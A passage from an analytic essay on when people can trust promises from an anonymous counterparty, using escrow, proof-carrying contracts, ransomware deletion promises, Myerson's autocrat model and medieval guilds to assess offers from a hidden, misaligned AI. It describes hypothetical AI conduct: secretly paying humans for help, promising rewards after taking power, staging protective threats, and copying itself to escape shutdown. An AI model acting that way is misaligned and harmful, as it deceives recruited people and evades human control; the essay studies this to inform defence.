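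An agent can open an account with only a name and an email address, so a worker may not learn who is behind it. She also can't tell from a confirmed deposit what the job is for. JURIST gives the hypothetical example of an agent trying to track a person's movements. It pays one worker to note when someone leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is outside a house at night. The escrow pays all three correctly, even though their combined work has helped a stalker.

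### Proof before every action

An ordinary escrow determines who gets the money after the work is over. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that also controls what an AI agent can do during the deal.

The two sides write their contract in a formal language that a computer can check. The contract contains clauses that must hold at every moment and a goal that, once met, releases the payment. The agent runs inside what Ciliberto and colleagues call an Airlock, a closed software environment in which it can affect the outside world only through certain tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will respect every clause, whatever happens in response. A small program checks the proof, which is easy even if the proof was hard to find, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

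In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the hotel has no rating yet and so no valid proof exists. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets the same 5 both times. Later, a fraudulent email tells it to send the passport to another address, and its attempt to do so also fails. It also claims the fee too early and is refused. Once it has made the bookings and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove that it has reached the goal, and it collects the €300 without the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass,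 the family gets the money back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as certain assumptions about the rest of the system are true. Unlike a smart contract that only holds a deposit, the system prevents breaches that money could not repair, such as leaking a passport. It also stops a payer from keeping the money by refusing to approve finished work, a risk workers face at RentAHuman.

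The assumptions rule out much of what could go wrong in practice. The proof checker and the Airlock's software must work correctly, and both sides need reliable evidence that the Airlock is running only that software. The descriptions of the tools must match what the tools do. The contract must also express what the two sides meant. For example, a family that forgot to specify the location could end up with three well-rated hotels in the wrong town.

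Some conditions also need a judgement that no formula can supply. For the hotel ratings, the family and the agency agree on an AI model and fixed instructions before the work starts, and they treat its rating as the truth. Choosing the model this early makes it harder for either side to influence the choice, but the model is still an oracle and can be wrong. It bases its ratings on photographs and reviews, so a hotel with flattering pictures and invented reviews might get an 8.

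The family's contract binds an agent that does the work, but a recipient of the $60 offer wants to bind an agent that pays. The Airlock could hold the AI's $60 and release it once there was proof that the recipient had done her task. For most human tasks, that proof would again depend on somebody's report. A hidden AI would also have to agree to run inside the Airlock, on computers that its owner might find.

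If it did agree, the contract could include a clause against revealing her name. The clause would bind only the copy of the AI inside the Airlock, and only what that copy did with the tools there. Another copy that had seen her name in the original offer could still publish it.

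## What does a show of capability prove?

A counterparty that cannot or will not put money in escrow may try to impress the recipient instead. An AI might show her a large balance in its account, or solve a problem that her department has given up on. If the display is genuine, she knows more about the AI's ability to keep its promise, but not about its willingness.

Suppose 100 strangers make her the same offer. Forty have no money, 40 have money but plan to cheat, and 20 have money and plan to pay. Before any test, her chance of payment is 20%. If she asks for proof of funds, the 60 with money pass, and her chance rises to one in three, just enough to break even on the $60 offer. A second, more spectacular proof of funds wouldn't raise it further, because the same 60 would pass again.

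Ransomware criminals, who encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, face this problem every day. They are anonymous and plainly dishonest, yet they have to persuade strangers to pay first. Because the victim is paying to undo harm the criminals have done, she may accept weaker evidence than someone should accept from a stranger with an attractive offer. A person who receives such an offer can usually refuse it and be no worse off.

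Many criminals also steal a copy of the files and threaten to publish it. They then sell a second promise, to delete the copy, which is much harder to check than the promise to decrypt.

### One decrypted file

Ransomware criminals may offer to decrypt a file for free to show that they have a working key. The victim sends them an encrypted file whose contents she knows, and an impostor without the key could hardly return a readable copy. But a criminal who has the key can always pass this test, even if he plans to disappear with the ransom.

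The test also shows only what the criminals can do that day. In *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, describes a case from January 2020. It was negotiating with a group that it believed to be Chinese and that used a type of ransomware with a fairly reliable record. The group stopped replying for several weeks, then said that a virus had made the whole team ill and that it could not deliver anything. Coveware took this for a bad excuse, but later decided that the criminals had quite likely caught COVID-19. A hidden AI could lose its ability to deliver just as suddenly.

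Some displays of capability are false. Voce and Morgan interviewed 33 Australian victims for *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks* (2026). Some attackers quoted a victim's password to support their claim that they were inside the victim's computer. One man recognised a password he had set in 2003, found nothing wrong with his computer, and deleted the messages. The sender had probably found the password in an old leak.

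Only one of the 33 admitted paying, and distrust was a common reason for refusing. One victim negotiated a small discount and was offered free decryption of one "non essential" file, but never believed he would get the rest back. Many of the others could restore their files from backups, so their refusals are only partly evidence of distrust.

Criminals also try to appear willing to deliver. Hoevel, Brinkmeier and Trang (2025), in *Trust Me If You Can!*, examined the websites of ten prominent ransomware groups and found six main features that build trust, including tools for proving decryption, channels for talking to the group, and ethical policies. In their analysis, the sites present the groups as competent, inclined to keep promises, and ready to act in the victim's interest. A decryption tool is hard to fake without the key, but any group can write an ethical policy in a few minutes,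 including one that plans to cheat.

Such features may still work. *Ransomware Splash Screens, Loss Aversion and Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which 93 people rated eight ransom demands modelled on real ones. Their willingness to pay depended mainly on how much they trusted the criminals to provide a key, and helpful, positive wording worked better than threats. Nobody had lost any files or paid any money, so real victims may react differently. An earlier study by Yilmaz and colleagues changed only the graphics, not the wording, and found no significant effect on payment.

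### When does returning the files pay?

A selfish criminal may still have a reason to keep his promise. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a criminal who attacks one new victim after another. Each victim values her files at v and expects to get them back with probability β if she pays. She pays the ransom r if βv is greater than r. The criminal then decides whether to return the files, which costs him c, mostly for helping victims decrypt them.

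Suppose that if he once takes the money and keeps the files, no later victim will pay him. Let q be the share of victims who pay while his record is clean, and δ the weight he gives to the next attack's earnings compared with this one's. Cheating earns him r now and nothing later. Returning the files every time earns him

r − c + q(r − c) × δ/(1 − δ).

This is more than r when

δ > c / (q(r − c) + c).

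With a ransom of $500, a cost of $10 and half of victims paying, the threshold is 10/255, or about 4%. (Cartwright and Cartwright give 2% for a nearly identical example because their calculation leaves out q, the share of victims who pay.) The same formula gives the 60% threshold for repeated $60 deals.

| | Counterparty receives | Cost of keeping its promise | Share of later people who accept | Weight on the future needed |
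|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $60 deal | $100 | $60 | all | 60% |
| Decryption | $500 | $10 | half | 4% |

Even a criminal who expects the police to catch him soon should return the files. His promise is believable because keeping it takes little effort. The remaining doubt is whether he has a key, and the free sample removes most of it.

A recipient could use this when bargaining with an AI. If the AI rewards her with software that would cost her $60 to buy but costs the AI only $1 to produce, the threshold falls from 60% to 1%. She should prefer rewards that are worth a lot to her and cost the AI little, provided that future recipients would hear of a default.

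The result depends heavily on how victims learn. If they judge a criminal by how he handled his last 500 payments, one default lowers a perfect record to 99.8%, and he has to cut his later ransoms by about $1 each. If he values each successive payment 10% less than the one before, those cuts cost him less than $9 in today's terms, while the default saves him $10. But in simulations with 1,000 victims, Cartwright and Cartwright found no benefit from cheating only some of the time. A patient criminal did best by always returning the files, and a very impatient one usually did best by never returning them.

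Reputation fails if victims cannot tell one criminal from another. A single criminal's honesty then hardly changes what victims expect, so he saves $10 by cheating and loses almost nothing. Real victims seem to be somewhere in between. Cartwright and Cartwright cite a 2018 survey in which about half of those who paid got their data back, though it does not show whether half the criminals were honest or most of them delivered half the time. An AI's honesty would also hardly change what recipients expect if they could not tell it from dishonest AIs.

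### Why nobody can confirm a deletion

A victim who pays for a decryption key soon finds out whether it works. If she pays criminals to delete stolen data, they can send her a video of the files disappearing, but they may have made another copy first. Any criminal can make such a video, whatever he plans to do with the data, so it should not change her estimate of whether the data will stay secret. The promise also has no end date, so a criminal who has kept the data secret for three years can still sell it tomorrow.

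Reputation cannot help much either, because later victims never hear of a broken promise that nobody can detect. The criminal can keep the data, and perhaps use it again, without harming their reputation.

Many advisers recommended paying LockBit, once a leading ransomware group, because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word, and it rarely published the data of victims who paid. In February 2024, police from several countries took over its systems and found data it had promised to delete. Victims could see only that their files had not appeared online, and they had taken this as evidence of deletion.

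Even a criminal who deletes his own copy of stolen data cannot guarantee that nobody else has one. Coveware describes a June 2026 attack on the software company Klue, in which a group called Icarus stole millions of sales records belonging to Klue's customers. Someone reportedly paid a ransom to have the records deleted. It then emerged that another criminal group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data.

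### PowerSchool and the deletion video

PowerSchool runs the most commonly used student record system in US schools. In September 2024, Matthew Lane, a college student in Massachusetts, entered its network with a contractor's login. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's charges in *United States of America v. Matthew D. Lane* (2025), he had the records copied to a rented server in Ukraine that December. On December 28, PowerSchool received a demand for 30 bitcoin, then about $2.85 million. The sender threatened to release the data of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, including medical information and Social Security numbers.

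The attack had not locked PowerSchool out of its systems, so the company did not need a key. It could buy only a promise not to publish the data, at a price of about four cents per person. PowerSchool has not disclosed how much it paid. According to the law firm Proskauer, the attacker then provided a video that supposedly showed the deletion. Tech.co's *60 Million Students and Teachers Targeted in PowerSchool Data Breach* reported that PowerSchool said it had "reasonable assurances" that no other copies existed.

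On May 4, 2025, somebody emailed school boards in Toronto and neighbouring Peel, demanding money to keep the same data private. Staff in North Carolina received similar emails. Dissent (2025), in *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*, reproduces a note demanding 25 bitcoin from the state within 72 hours, nearly as much as the original demand to the whole company. The note carried the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known hacking group, but Dissent could not confirm who had sent it. Langreo and Prothero (2025) report in *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools* that North Carolina refused to negotiate. PowerSchool confirmed that samples matched the data stolen in December, and said there had always been a risk that the criminals would not delete the stolen data.

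According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), PowerSchool later told the regulator that the group had shown it a deletion video and repeated its promise not to publish. The group also told PowerSchool that one member had "gone rogue" and sent the new demands. If this is true, some of the criminals may have meant to keep the promise but could not make a colleague keep it.

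Lane had told a similar story before. In April 2024 he demanded $200,000 from a telecommunications company for not publishing its customers' data. After he sent samples at the company's request, it pointed out that somebody using the same account had earlier advised it not to pay, because several copies were circulating. Lane replied that a member of his group had split off with the data, that the group had dealt with him, and that the group now had the only copy. The samples proved that Lane had the data, but he had no way to prove that there were no other copies.

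A court sentenced Lane to four years in prison in October 2025 and ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). But he forfeited only about $161,000, and roughly $3 million of criminal proceeds is still missing, as CyberScoop's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison* reports. Finding the counterparty did not bring back most of the money or any copies of the data.

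By November 2025, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario had seen no evidence that anyone had published or sold the data. The ransom PowerSchool paid may have prevented this, but one would expect the same if the criminals were saving the data for further extortion. The commissioner advised institutions to assume that thieves may still use stolen data unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Her counterpart in Saskatchewan likewise wrote that nobody could ever confirm the deletion, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Ransom paid to hackers over Sask. school data is 'no guarantee'*.

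PowerSchool also offered students and teachers two years of free credit monitoring, which helps them whether or not the criminals keep their promise. Someone who has given an AI a password can similarly protect themselves by changing the password instead of relying on the AI to forget it.

### How often victims pay for each promise

If victims recognise that they can check a decryption but not a deletion, they should pay for deletion less often than for decryption. The published figures fit this prediction but are weak evidence for it.

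| Source and period | Which victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2025 | All its cases | 23% |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2025 | Data stolen but not encrypted | 19% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Data stolen but not encrypted | 15% |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Data encrypted | 48% |

The figures for 2025 come from Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). They cover only companies that hired Coveware, and the number of cases is probably small. Coveware's percentages by industry and company size for the second quarter of 2026 are all consistent with a total of 99 cases, only some of which involved data theft without encryption. If there were 50 such cases in each quarter, the fall from 19% to 15% would be a difference of about two clients. Coveware notes that this rate tends to fluctuate.

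Coveware also has an interest in the subject, since it sells help to extortion victims and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, which companies need to recover without paying. Coveware openly campaigns against paying ransoms and hopes the payment rate will approach zero. Its clients presumably hear the same arguments, so their low payment rate may partly reflect its advice.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a much higher rate, 48%, from a very different group. Sophos, a security company, surveyed 2,158 technology managers in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. The 48% covers only organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted. Encryption can stop a business from working, so a key that restores the files is worth a lot to it. Some of these organisations had also lost data to theft, so their payments may have bought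 both promises.

However, most of the gap between 15% and 48% probably comes from differences between the samples. The median payment was $769,000 in the Sophos survey and $150,000 among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's own figures suggest a much smaller gap. In the third quarter of 2025, it confirmed encryption in nearly nine of ten cases, so the payment rate in those cases cannot have been far above the overall rate of 23%. The rate was 19% in cases where criminals had only stolen data.

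Coveware attributes the latest fall partly to victims' growing awareness of what can go wrong after they pay. But there are other explanations:

- Privacy lawyers now seldom advise paying to suppress a leak, and many companies start from a policy of not paying.
- Criminals often steal the same customer data more than once a year, so even an honest deletion is worth less.
- Attackers have turned to larger companies, which have increasingly resisted paying.

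Better backups help explain why fewer victims pay for keys, but not why fewer pay to have stolen files deleted, because a backup does not stop anyone from publishing them. In the Sophos survey, 66% of organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover, yet the share that paid was close to its four-year average of about half.

A few victims still pay a great deal for a promise they cannot check. The average payment Coveware reported rose to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of large payments over stolen data, many of them from law firms. It can make sense for a firm that would lose $40 million if its clients' secrets came out to pay $2 million, provided that paying lowers the chance of publication by more than five percentage points. So other people's acceptance of a stranger's offer is poor evidence that they believed it, since some may have accepted only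 because they had a lot at stake.

### An AI that shows its wealth or skill

A recipient can apply the same reasoning to whatever an AI shows her.

| What the AI does | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a screenshot of a bank balance | Almost nothing | Whether the money exists |
| Moves $1 million between two accounts at a time she chooses | That it controls no money | Whether she will get any, and how many others it has promised the same money |
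| Solves a hard technical problem that she sets | That it has no access to a capable AI | Whether it is the AI it describes, and whether it will help her later |
| Quotes her private emails | That it has never seen them | Whether it got them from her computer or an old leak, and what it will do with them |

The recipient learns more if she sets the test herself, as a ransomware victim does when she picks the file the attacker must decrypt. She might ask the AI to move $1,371.26 at noon, which an old recording could not show. But a swindler can rent a commercial AI model and present its answers as the work of a secret superintelligence, so a technical display is weak evidence of who is behind the offer.

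A display is also better evidence the more closely it resembles what was promised. When a ransomware gang decrypts one file, the victim gets a sample of what she wants. But if an AI promises someone ten years of protection and breaks into a bank's computers to show its abilities, it hasn't given her a sample of that protection. In ten years it may not have the same abilities, or even exist. It may also need her less as it becomes more powerful, which would weaken its reason to keep its word.

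A $60 payment is trivial to an AI with $1 billion. But if the AI has promised $60 to each of a million people, it is deciding whether to pay $60 million in total, or 6% of everything it has. A display of wealth would therefore reassure a recipient more if she knew that she was one of only a few.

Some displays should even lower her estimate of the AI's willingness to keep its promises. If it proves its skill by reading her email, it also shows that it will invade her privacy when doing so is useful to it. If the $1 million turns out to be stolen, she learns that it takes other people's money.

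Shows of protective power need particular care, because the AI may have created the danger. A ransomware criminal can restore the files because he encrypted them. If an AI warns a recipient that hackers will attack her computer on Friday and then stops the attack, she has good evidence that the AI can influence such attacks, but she can't tell whether it defended her from somebody else or launched the attack itself.

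## Are promises weaker when each recipient bargains alone?

Even a recipient who is sure that an AI can pay her may not know how it has treated anyone else. If it writes to a million people separately and asks each of them to keep quiet, only the AI and one recipient know about each deal. If the AI cheats one of them, it loses her future help, but the other 999,999 keep helping it.

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a leader who promises his supporters an income if they help him win power. The AI in the Cold Takes essay makes a similar promise to treat its helpers well once it is in charge.

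### The least a supporter will accept

In Myerson's model, the ruler of an island collects its income. Now and then a challenger arrives, and the ruler must win a battle to stay in power. Each side relies on captains, who bring troops. A captain bears a cost whenever he fights, and his leader can reward him only after winning.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Myerson's example |
|---|---|---|
| R | The island's income per year | 90 |
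| δ | The discount rate, which measures impatience | 0.05 |
| λ | The average number of challengers per year | 0.2 |
| c | What one battle costs a captain | 5 |
| s | How strongly numbers affect the outcome of a battle | 1.5 |
| n and m | The number of captains on the leader's side and on his rival's | varies |
| y | The yearly income the leader promises each captain | varies |
| p | The leader's chance of winning a battle | nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ) |

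Equal forces each have a 50% chance of winning. With s at 1.5, a leader with twice as many captains as his rival wins 74% of the time.

An income of y a year that lasts until the next challenger arrives is worth y/(δ + λ) today, because both impatience (δ) and the risk of a challenge (λ) reduce its value. With δ + λ = 0.25, an income of 2.5 a year is worth 2.5/0.25, or 10.

A captain who joins a battle pays c for a chance p of earning y until the next one. If y is the least he will accept, he only just breaks even on each battle, so the prospect of later battles adds nothing. Therefore p × y/(δ + λ) = c, and the least acceptable income, Y, is

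Y = c(δ + λ)/p.

If both sides have 30 captains, p is 1/2 and Y is 2.5. Each captain pays 5 for an even chance of something worth 10.

Once the leader has won, the captains have already done their part. If he keeps paying n of them, he has R − ny a year for himself until somebody defeats him, which happens at an average rate of λ(1 − p) a year. The value of ruling, V, is then

V = (R − ny)/(δ + λ(1 − p)).

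With 30 captains on each side, he pays out 75 of his 90, leaving 15, so V is 15/0.15 = 100. If he paid nobody, he would keep the whole 90 until the next challenger beat him unopposed, which is worth 90/0.25 = 360. Even certain defeat in the next battle would therefore not make him keep his word.

### Who reacts when the leader cheats

Myerson compares leaders by what happens after they cheat a captain. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately. A captain he cheats will not fight for him again, but the others never hear of it and go on fighting for the same pay, unaware that their side is weaker. With 30 captains on each side, dropping one saves the leader 2.5 a year and lowers his chance of winning only from 50% to 48.7%, so the value of ruling rises from 100 to about 115. Captains who foresee this will not join him.

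He can still make believable promises to a small force, because he keeps more of the island's income and so has more to lose in a defeat. Against a rival with 12.03 captains (the model allows fractions), he can credibly promise to pay about 13 captains of his own. Dropping the last of them would save him about 2.4 a year, but the extra risk of defeat would cost him the same amount. He cannot raise any force against a rival with more than 12.03 captains.

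Now suppose the captains meet regularly, in what Myerson calls a weak court. If the leader cheats one of them, they all hear about it and nobody fights for him again. A leader who will lose all his captains might as well stop paying them all, so cheating is worth 360 to him, and he will keep his promises only if V is at least that high. V can be that high against an enemy force of up to 16.13 captains. At that limit, he has 25.6 captains, a two-thirds chance of winning each battle and 42 a year for himself, which makes V exactly 360.

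In a strong court, the captains can also overthrow him at once. He then gains nothing by cheating, so he will keep any promise that he can afford.

| Who reacts if he cheats one captain | His best force against 12.03 captains | His best force against 30 captains | Strongest rival against which he can raise a force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that captain | about 13 | none | 12.03 |
| All the captains, at the next battle | about 31 | none | 16.13 |
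| All the captains, immediately | about 31 | 30 | 38.1 |

Letting the captains talk to one another raises the strength of the rivals a leader can face by only a third, while letting them remove him more than triples it. But talk makes a large difference against a weak rival. With 31 captains instead of 13, the leader's chance of beating a rival who has 12 rises from 53% to about 80%. The leader himself therefore gains from a court. Myerson proves that an absolute leader would always do better if he could commit to paying more captains than he can credibly promise to pay in private.

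In this example, leaders who can choose the size of their forces settle on 30 captains each, and a leader without a strong court then gets no supporters. Myerson chose the numbers for illustration, but he shows that this last result holds whenever s is above about 0.76.

Captains in a court also have a reason to complain honestly. In the example with 30 on each side, a captain's future income is worth 10 to him after the cost of later battles, and he would lose it if his false complaint brought the leader down. A captain whom the leader has already cheated has no such income left to lose. A recipient who has just collected a single $60 payment loses nothing by falsely claiming that the AI cheated her, so other recipients have less reason to believe a true complaint.

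Captains also need to know how many others have joined. Against 30 rivals, nobody should join a force smaller than 6.24, even if the leader shares out the island's entire income, because he is so unlikely to win. A person is in a similar position if an AI privately promises to reward her after it takes power. The promise may be worthless unless thousands of others are also helping, and she can't count them.

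### Making a cheated supporter expensive to replace

So far, we have assumed that the leader cannot replace a captain he has cheated. If he could recruit new captains for nothing, he would have no reason to pay any of them, so nobody would fight for him. An AI that can write to millions of people is nearly in this position.

New captains can protect themselves by demanding an advance. Myerson shows that an advance of y/λ, on top of the later income, is enough. In the example this is five years' pay, because challengers arrive every five years on average. A leader who has to pay that much for each recruit will not hire more captains than he wants to keep. A captain can therefore infer something from the advance about the size of the force that he could otherwise learn only by talking to the other captains. Myerson compares the advance to what partners give up to start a relationship in Ghosh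 and Ray's model, where new partners cannot learn how someone treated earlier ones.

The limit of 12.03 still applies with the advance, however. Above that limit, a leader still gains by dropping captains after the battle, whatever he has already paid them. Advances for thirteen captains would also cost him more than 150, which is over a year and a half of income from an island that he may not yet rule.

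Recipients of the $60 offer could use the same method if the deal repeated every month. If every new recipient demanded a $60 gift before her first task, replacing a recipient would cost the AI as much as paying her. An honest AI would recover the gift from its $40 profits within two months. But any recipient who waived the gift would let the AI cheaply replace someone it had cheated.

### Merchants who boycotted together

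Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that medieval merchants faced a similar problem and solved it by organising. A ruler could promise to protect foreign traders, then rob them or let others rob them. Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (2006), a later version of the argument, explains why a cheated trader's threat to stay away was too weak to deter the ruler.

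Suppose x traders generate trade worth 200x − x²/100 dollars a year. Each additional trader adds less than the one before, and the total peaks at $1 million with 10,000 traders. The ruler collects 5% of the trade's value in tax and spends 2% of it on protection. With 10,000 traders, each trades $100 a year on average, so leaving one unprotected saves the ruler $2.

If only the cheated trader stays away, trade falls by one cent a year. If he warns nine friends and all ten stay away, trade falls by $1 a year and the ruler's net income by 3 cents. A patient ruler, who values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, counts all the future losses as 27 cents today, so he still gains by cheating. But a boycott by all 10,000 traders would cost him $30,000 a year, which he would count as $270,000 today. Leaving everyone unprotected would save him at most $20,000, so he does better to protect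 them all.

In this example, cheating a trader would be a mistake only if at least 28 traders stayed away as a result. In Greif's model, which treats each trader as vanishingly small, word of mouth is never enough to deter cheating at the peak level of trade if each victim's story reaches only a fixed number of people.

A boycott also gives traders a reason to break it. Once most traders have left, the few who remain are worth more to the ruler, so he can credibly promise to treat them well. Greif argues that guilds therefore needed to punish members who traded during a boycott.

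The history of German merchants in Bruges fits this account. In 1280 they and most other foreign traders moved their business to Aardenburg. Bruges agreed to new terms two years later, but it kept its word only to the better-organised groups, such as the Italians and Spaniards. The Germans' association in Bruges could not stop Germans from elsewhere trading in the city during a boycott. In 1284 several German towns shut out merchants from Bremen for refusing to join an embargo on Norway, which showed that the towns could discipline their own side. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans alone boycotted Bruges, and this time the city respected the resulting agreement.

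Greif also notes that rulers often encouraged foreign merchants to organise. This makes sense if a guild made the ruler's promises more believable, but it would be strange if guilds existed only to bargain for a larger share of the profits.

Other scholars dispute both the history and the model. Ogilvie (2014) argues in *The Economics of Guilds* that security came mainly from rulers and towns, and that merchants outside the guilds easily obtained guarantees too. In 1148 the ruler of Champagne declared that he would not tolerate attacks on merchants travelling to his fairs, because such attacks would ruin the fairs. If Ogilvie is right, a guild was not always necessary. But the rulers of Champagne gave their guarantees publicly and to all merchants, so their example does not show that separate, secret promises would have worked.

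Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) make the mathematical objection in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, showing that the result depends on how much the ruler saves by cheating. If protecting 10,000 traders costs hardly more than protecting 9,999, he saves almost nothing by neglecting one, and that trader's own threat to leave can be enough to deter him. But they accept that the original result holds if the ruler gains by seizing goods. An AI that withholds $60 saves the full $60, so it is more like a ruler who seizes goods. Von der Fehr and Harbord also argue that a boycott can hold without punishing those who break it, if the merchants demand compensation for the victims.

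### What secrecy costs the counterparty

Myerson's and Greif's arguments, though not about AI, suggest that a counterparty is less credible when it keeps recipients apart. Suppose an AI needs 900 people a month, promises each of them $60, and has 1,000 willing to work. After each month there is an 80% chance of another, so it expects four more on average. If it cheats 100 people, it saves $6,000 and replaces them with the 100 in reserve, and nobody else reacts because each deal is bilateral.

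If all 1,000 heard about the cheating and refused to work again, the AI would lose $36,000 a month in profit, or $144,000 over the four months it expects. Cheating all 900 of its workers would save it only $54,000, so it would do better to pay everyone.

Joint punishment works here because the AI can easily replace any one person but not all of them. It would not deter cheating if the arrangement were likely to end soon. If the chance of another month were only 50%, the AI would save $54,000 by cheating everyone but lose only an expected $36,000.

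The AI may accept the loss of credibility because secrecy has large advantages for it. It can offer each recipient the lowest reward she will accept, tell each of them that she is the only one, and keep them from refusing together. Secrecy also limits the damage when someone reports it. Suppose each helper independently has a 1% chance of going to the authorities. If the deals are separate, a helper who reports the AI may expose only her own deal. If the AI introduces 100 helpers to one another, there is a 63% chance that at least one will expose the whole group. In groups of ten, each group's risk is just under 10%, but a helper the AI cheats can then warn only nine others. Those nine might also be copies of the AI, much as the workers in a task scammer's group chat are fake.

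Myerson suggests that a secret organisation such as al-Qaeda may depend on a secure base where activists can meet their leaders and one another. A hidden AI could hardly provide such a base for a million strangers without letting investigators in.

An honest counterparty may prefer bilateral deals because they are easier to adjust. In *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, Levin finds that a firm binds itself more strongly by making commitments to its whole workforce, but that such commitments are hard to change when circumstances do. A recipient who bargains alone still loses the protection that other people's reactions to a broken promise would have given her.

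Laboratory evidence also suggests that secret offers are less believable. In *Communication in Vertical Markets*, Möllers, Normann and Snyder (2016) had participants play a supplier and two competing shops. The supplier could earn the most by selling each shop a small quantity at a high price, because scarcity would keep retail prices up. But neither shop could see the other's offer, and the supplier could gain by secretly selling more to one of them. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, the three players together earned only about two-thirds of their possible maximum.

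When the supplier chatted privately with each shop, the total quantity moved about halfway from the ordinary competitive level to the most profitable one. When all three could chat together, it nearly reached the most profitable level. Nobody could enforce what anyone said in the chats, but the shared chat made it harder for the supplier to promise one thing and do another.

Open chat made the supplier more believable but hardly changed its profits, while the shops' profits more than doubled. Myerson's leader, by contrast, wants a court because it wins him more support. An AI in the supplier's position might stay secretive because its recipients would use any chance to talk to demand better terms.

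Communication does not always help recipients. Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* studies a seller that tries to keep a competitor out by signing buyers to exclusive contracts. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, communication between buyers weakened these contracts and led to more generous offers. When it could offer different terms, it shut out the competitor more often, and communication between buyers made it use divide-and-conquer offers more often. An AI might similarly be able to buy off a few members of a group at the expense of the rest. But secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude its competitor profitably, which again suggests that secrecy can work against the party making the offers.

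### Could recipients find out anyway?

A million people are unlikely to keep a secret, and a single social media post can reach more of them than any medieval guild could. An AI that expects leaks therefore has some reason to pay. But many victims will stay silent, because to complain they would have to admit that they helped the AI. Even the Mechanical Turk workers, who had nothing to hide, were slow to expose the researchers' planted reviews. When a victim does complain, others still have to believe the complaint and care enough to turn the AI down. Myerson notes that a leader's supporters may not react if he cheats people they see as outsiders.

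Recipients would not each have to follow a million deals. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that institutions such as the private judges of medieval commerce can make reputations effective even if traders know little about one another. A modern equivalent might keep a public list of unpaid claims. It would need a way to reject false claims, and an AI that hides its identity would be hard to list.

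If the AI puts the full payment in escrow, recipients don't need to punish it jointly, because an honest custodian will pay each of them regardless of how the AI has treated the others. But Myerson's leader can't deposit income from an island he hasn't yet conquered, so he needs a court.

### If recipients do not think about the others

Secrecy makes a counterparty less credible only if recipients think about how it might be dealing with the others, and many may not. Möllers and colleagues describe two ways a shop might react to a surprisingly large offer. It might assume that its rival has received the same offer, and turn down terms that would be bad if both accepted. Or it might assume that its rival's offer is unchanged, and accept. Neither assumption alone fitted the results of the earlier experiment, and the researchers proposed that some players reason one way and some the other.

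A recipient of the second kind may believe an AI's promise because her own deal looks good, without asking whether it can keep the same promise to a million people. If most recipients reason like this, the AI loses very little through secrecy. Myerson accepts that tyrants such as Stalin have abused their own supporters, and concludes that people who help such leaders to power must have misjudged them. His model is therefore a better guide to what a recipient should believe than to what people will do.

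### If the AI needs no lasting support

In Myerson's model, a ruler keeps paying his captains partly because he will need them again, so the force that a weak court can support shrinks towards zero as challengers become very rare. An AI that needs one password, and nothing from anyone afterwards, has no reason to fear a boycott, even if every recipient knows that it broke its promise.

Recipients are in a stronger position if they still control something the AI needs. Suppose it runs on servers that 1,000 people rent for it, and it could survive losing 100 people's servers but not everyone's. If it deals with each person separately, it can stop paying 100 of them and keep running. But if all 1,000 know one another and agree to switch off their servers the day it misses a payment to any of them, they can enforce its promises almost as well as a strong court could. They would have to agree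 before the AI could copy itself elsewhere, and each would have to trust the others not to accept a private payment to leave a server running.

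## Will protection last once the recipient is no longer needed?

If an AI cheats one of the people who rent servers to it, they can switch the servers off, but this threat only works while the AI needs the servers. A misaligned AI might promise some rewards that it would deliver much later, such as looking after its helpers once it is in charge or protecting them from anyone who wants to punish them for helping it.

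Protection is harder to promise than money, partly because it has no end. The deal is over once the recipient has her $60, but a counterparty that promises to keep her safe can change its mind in any later year. If it has a 95% chance of continuing each year, the chance that it is still protecting her is 60% after ten years and 21% after thirty.

A custodian can hold money for a recipient, but it can't hold protection. It could hold $200,000 for a new home in another country, which would help her protect herself, but she might still be in danger there.

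She also learns little from staying safe, because a bluffer that does nothing is exposed only when a danger arises, and that danger may kill her. Suppose a danger arises in one year out of fifty on average, and she initially thinks that half of such counterparties would protect her. A bluffer has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without being exposed. After ten safe years, her estimate should rise only from 50% to 55%.

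### A party that will soon be stronger

Political scientists have studied promises between parties whose relative strength is changing, mostly to explain wars. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because wars are costly, there is, under very broad conditions, some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that one side cannot commit to keeping it.

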